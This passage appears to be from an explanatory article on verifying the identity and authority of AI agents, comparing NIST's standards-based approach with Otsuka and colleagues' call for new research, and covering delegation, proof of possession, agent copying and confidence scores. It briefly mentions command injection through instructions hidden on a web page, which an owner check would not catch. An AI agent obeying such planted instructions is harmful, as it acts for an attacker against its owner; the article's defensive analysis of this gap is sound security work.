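Most agents send requests to an AI model on another company's servers. BAID can prove that a reply came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which model produced it or whether the answer was sensible. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a method that uses a model's internal calculations to show that a particular model produced an output. SVIP might fill part of this gap, but it can't show that nobody manipulated the model's reasoning.

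The face check verifies the comparison but not the camera, so an attacker who had copied the stored list might submit it as a new scan. The device would need a trustworthy camera to prevent this.

Lin and colleagues say the owner check prevents command injection. It could stop a stranger from operating the agent directly, but, like SPIFFE, it wouldn't detect an instruction hidden on a web page.

### Extend the old standards or start again?

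Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone won't close the five gaps. They want foundational research and an identity system designed for agents from first principles. NIST sees established identity standards as the foundation for future protocols and wants companies to stop sharing credentials, storing long-lived keys and granting broad access. AIMS follows NIST's approach.

NIST has a good case for starting with old precautions. Proof of possession would have made Drift's stolen tokens much harder to use, and deploying it required no new theory of identity. NIST also accepts that standards will have to change. It points to Transaction Tokens as one way to keep authority from growing as agents pass it on. This draft method carries information about a request through a chain of people and agents.

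Some readers disagreed in comments on NIST's post. One argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. A reader from the identity company Hushmesh pointed out that accepting another organisation's agent means relying on that organisation's staff, servers and key storage. If the agent works through three companies, the last service depends on all of them. The reader argued that this requires a new architecture. Hushmesh is developing one, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

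The two approaches conflict less when the five gaps are considered separately. Delegation mostly needs engineering and agreement, since AIP has shown that a short chain of signed grants can be quick to check. Research can reduce the overhead of proofs, but companies can avoid much of it by using proofs only for risky actions. Whether small developers should get help with registration is a policy question.

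Closing the intent gap would require identity systems to do more than people have ever expected of them. A passport doesn't reveal why its holder is travelling, and a bank login doesn't show that a customer has fallen for a fraud. Banks deal with this through spending limits, delays and checks for unusual payments. Otsuka and colleagues ask whether cryptography can ever prove intent, or whether human oversight has to take over.

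Agents can be copied, which is a better reason for new research. No current credential can reliably show that an agent is the only copy, even if each copy runs approved code on a secure chip. Platforms can sometimes work around this by setting one limit for all of an owner's agents. A bank could let the design firm spend $5,000 a day whether it ran one agent or fifty. But the bank would need to recognise the firm each time, and the firm could still get around the limit by using a straw owner.

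Consumers may settle on a method before researchers do. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. If a new system required Leila to manage keys and approve every credential, she would probably choose an assistant that only needed her password, even if the new system were better designed.

Otsuka and colleagues propose replacing the usual valid-or-invalid result of an identity check with a confidence score. The agent would declare who it is, whom it acts for and what it can do. Other systems would record its behaviour, and the score would fall if that behaviour stopped matching the declaration. A bank might use a falling score to decide when to call a customer. But Otsuka and colleagues give no formula for the score and report no test of it. A shop would still need a rule for handling an agent whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.7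 halfway through an order.
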